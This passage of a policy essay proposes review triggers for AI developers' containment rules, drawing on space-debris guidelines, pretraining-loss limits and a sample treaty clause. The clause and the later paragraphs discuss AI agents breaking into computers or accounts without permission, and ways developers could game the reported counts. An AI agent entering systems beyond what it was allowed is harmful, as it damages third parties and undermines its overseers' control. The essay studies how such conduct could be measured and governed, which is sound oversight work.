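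These rules apply earlier in a model's development than the old ones did, at a stage where the July breach showed they were needed. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition of the framework itself. Under the 2025 edition, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI can loosen the rules again without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

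Because a single space agency can block any change to the IADC's guidelines, they are slow to tighten but also hard to weaken. None of the four revisions so far has relaxed the 25-year rule. A shared AI rule could let any developer tighten its own version immediately but require the other developers' consent to loosen it.

### A review that starts by itself

The IADC guidelines "may be updated as new information becomes available", which lets the members decide when. ESA plans to revise its policy by 2030, after studying which requirements its projects struggle to meet. Setting a date is better than leaving it open, but a fixed date suits AI poorly because the speed of progress can change so much between reviews.

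A common measure of that progress is pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.04 would have taken 22 months at the old rate and takes three months at the new one. A committee that met every two years would have kept up before 2026, but it would now be reviewing rules written for much weaker models.

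In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes "common limits" based on perplexity, another way of expressing loss, together with other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, supports successive limits but does not specify where the first should be.

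Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Developers usually report the average loss per token, the pieces of text that a model reads. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, and the second looks far more advanced. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both.

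A shared limit would also need a shared text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI measured loss on its own private code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and supports shared measures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. A model could become much better at breaking into computers while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

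Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if AI improves as much in one year as it normally would in two, and if automated research is a plausible cause. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth in one year, because two normal years would give 9 × 9. The threshold adjusts to the speed of the field, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met.

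For shared infrastructure, it would be more direct to measure hacking ability and actual break-ins. A review clause for a group of developers might read:

> The signatories will review their containment rules if (a) a model one of them trained completes more than half of the tasks in a private hacking test kept by the evaluator named in Annex D, or (b) over three months, their agents enter computers or accounts without permission in more than 1 in 1,000 sessions with an outside connection. The evaluator will announce when either condition is met and then set a harder test. If the signatories have not agreed on new rules within 60 days, the stricter rules in Annex E will apply until they do.

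The last sentence of the clause matters most, because regular reviews alone may not strengthen a weak rule. If the IADC had promised a review every time the number of working satellites doubled, it would have held three between the end of 2018 and November 2026. It issued three revisions in that period anyway, and all of them kept the 25-year limit. Under the clause, a member that blocks agreement gets the stricter rules instead of the old ones, so members who want no change no longer benefit from delay. Some developers would refuse to sign for that reason. Others might insist on mild rules in Annex E, but those rules would still be easier to negotiate before anyone knew whose model would trigger the review.

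The clause counts the break-ins of all signatories together because small numbers are misleading. Suppose the true rate is steady at 1 in 2,000. A developer with 1,000 connected sessions expects half a break-in, and the chance that it has two or more, and so exceeds the limit by bad luck, is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. A group with 20,000 sessions expects ten break-ins and would need 21 to exceed the limit, which has a chance of about 0.2%. The drawback is that a careless developer can hide among careful ones, so the evaluator should also publish each company's figures.

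Developers could lower the rate by running thousands of harmless sessions with a connection. The evaluator could deal with this by counting only sessions in which agents work on difficult tasks. Developers could also lower the rate by not looking for break-ins, but reports from website owners and cloud providers would help reveal those. The hacking test is a useful second trigger because it doesn't depend on the developers' own counts and can start a review before anyone has suffered a loss.
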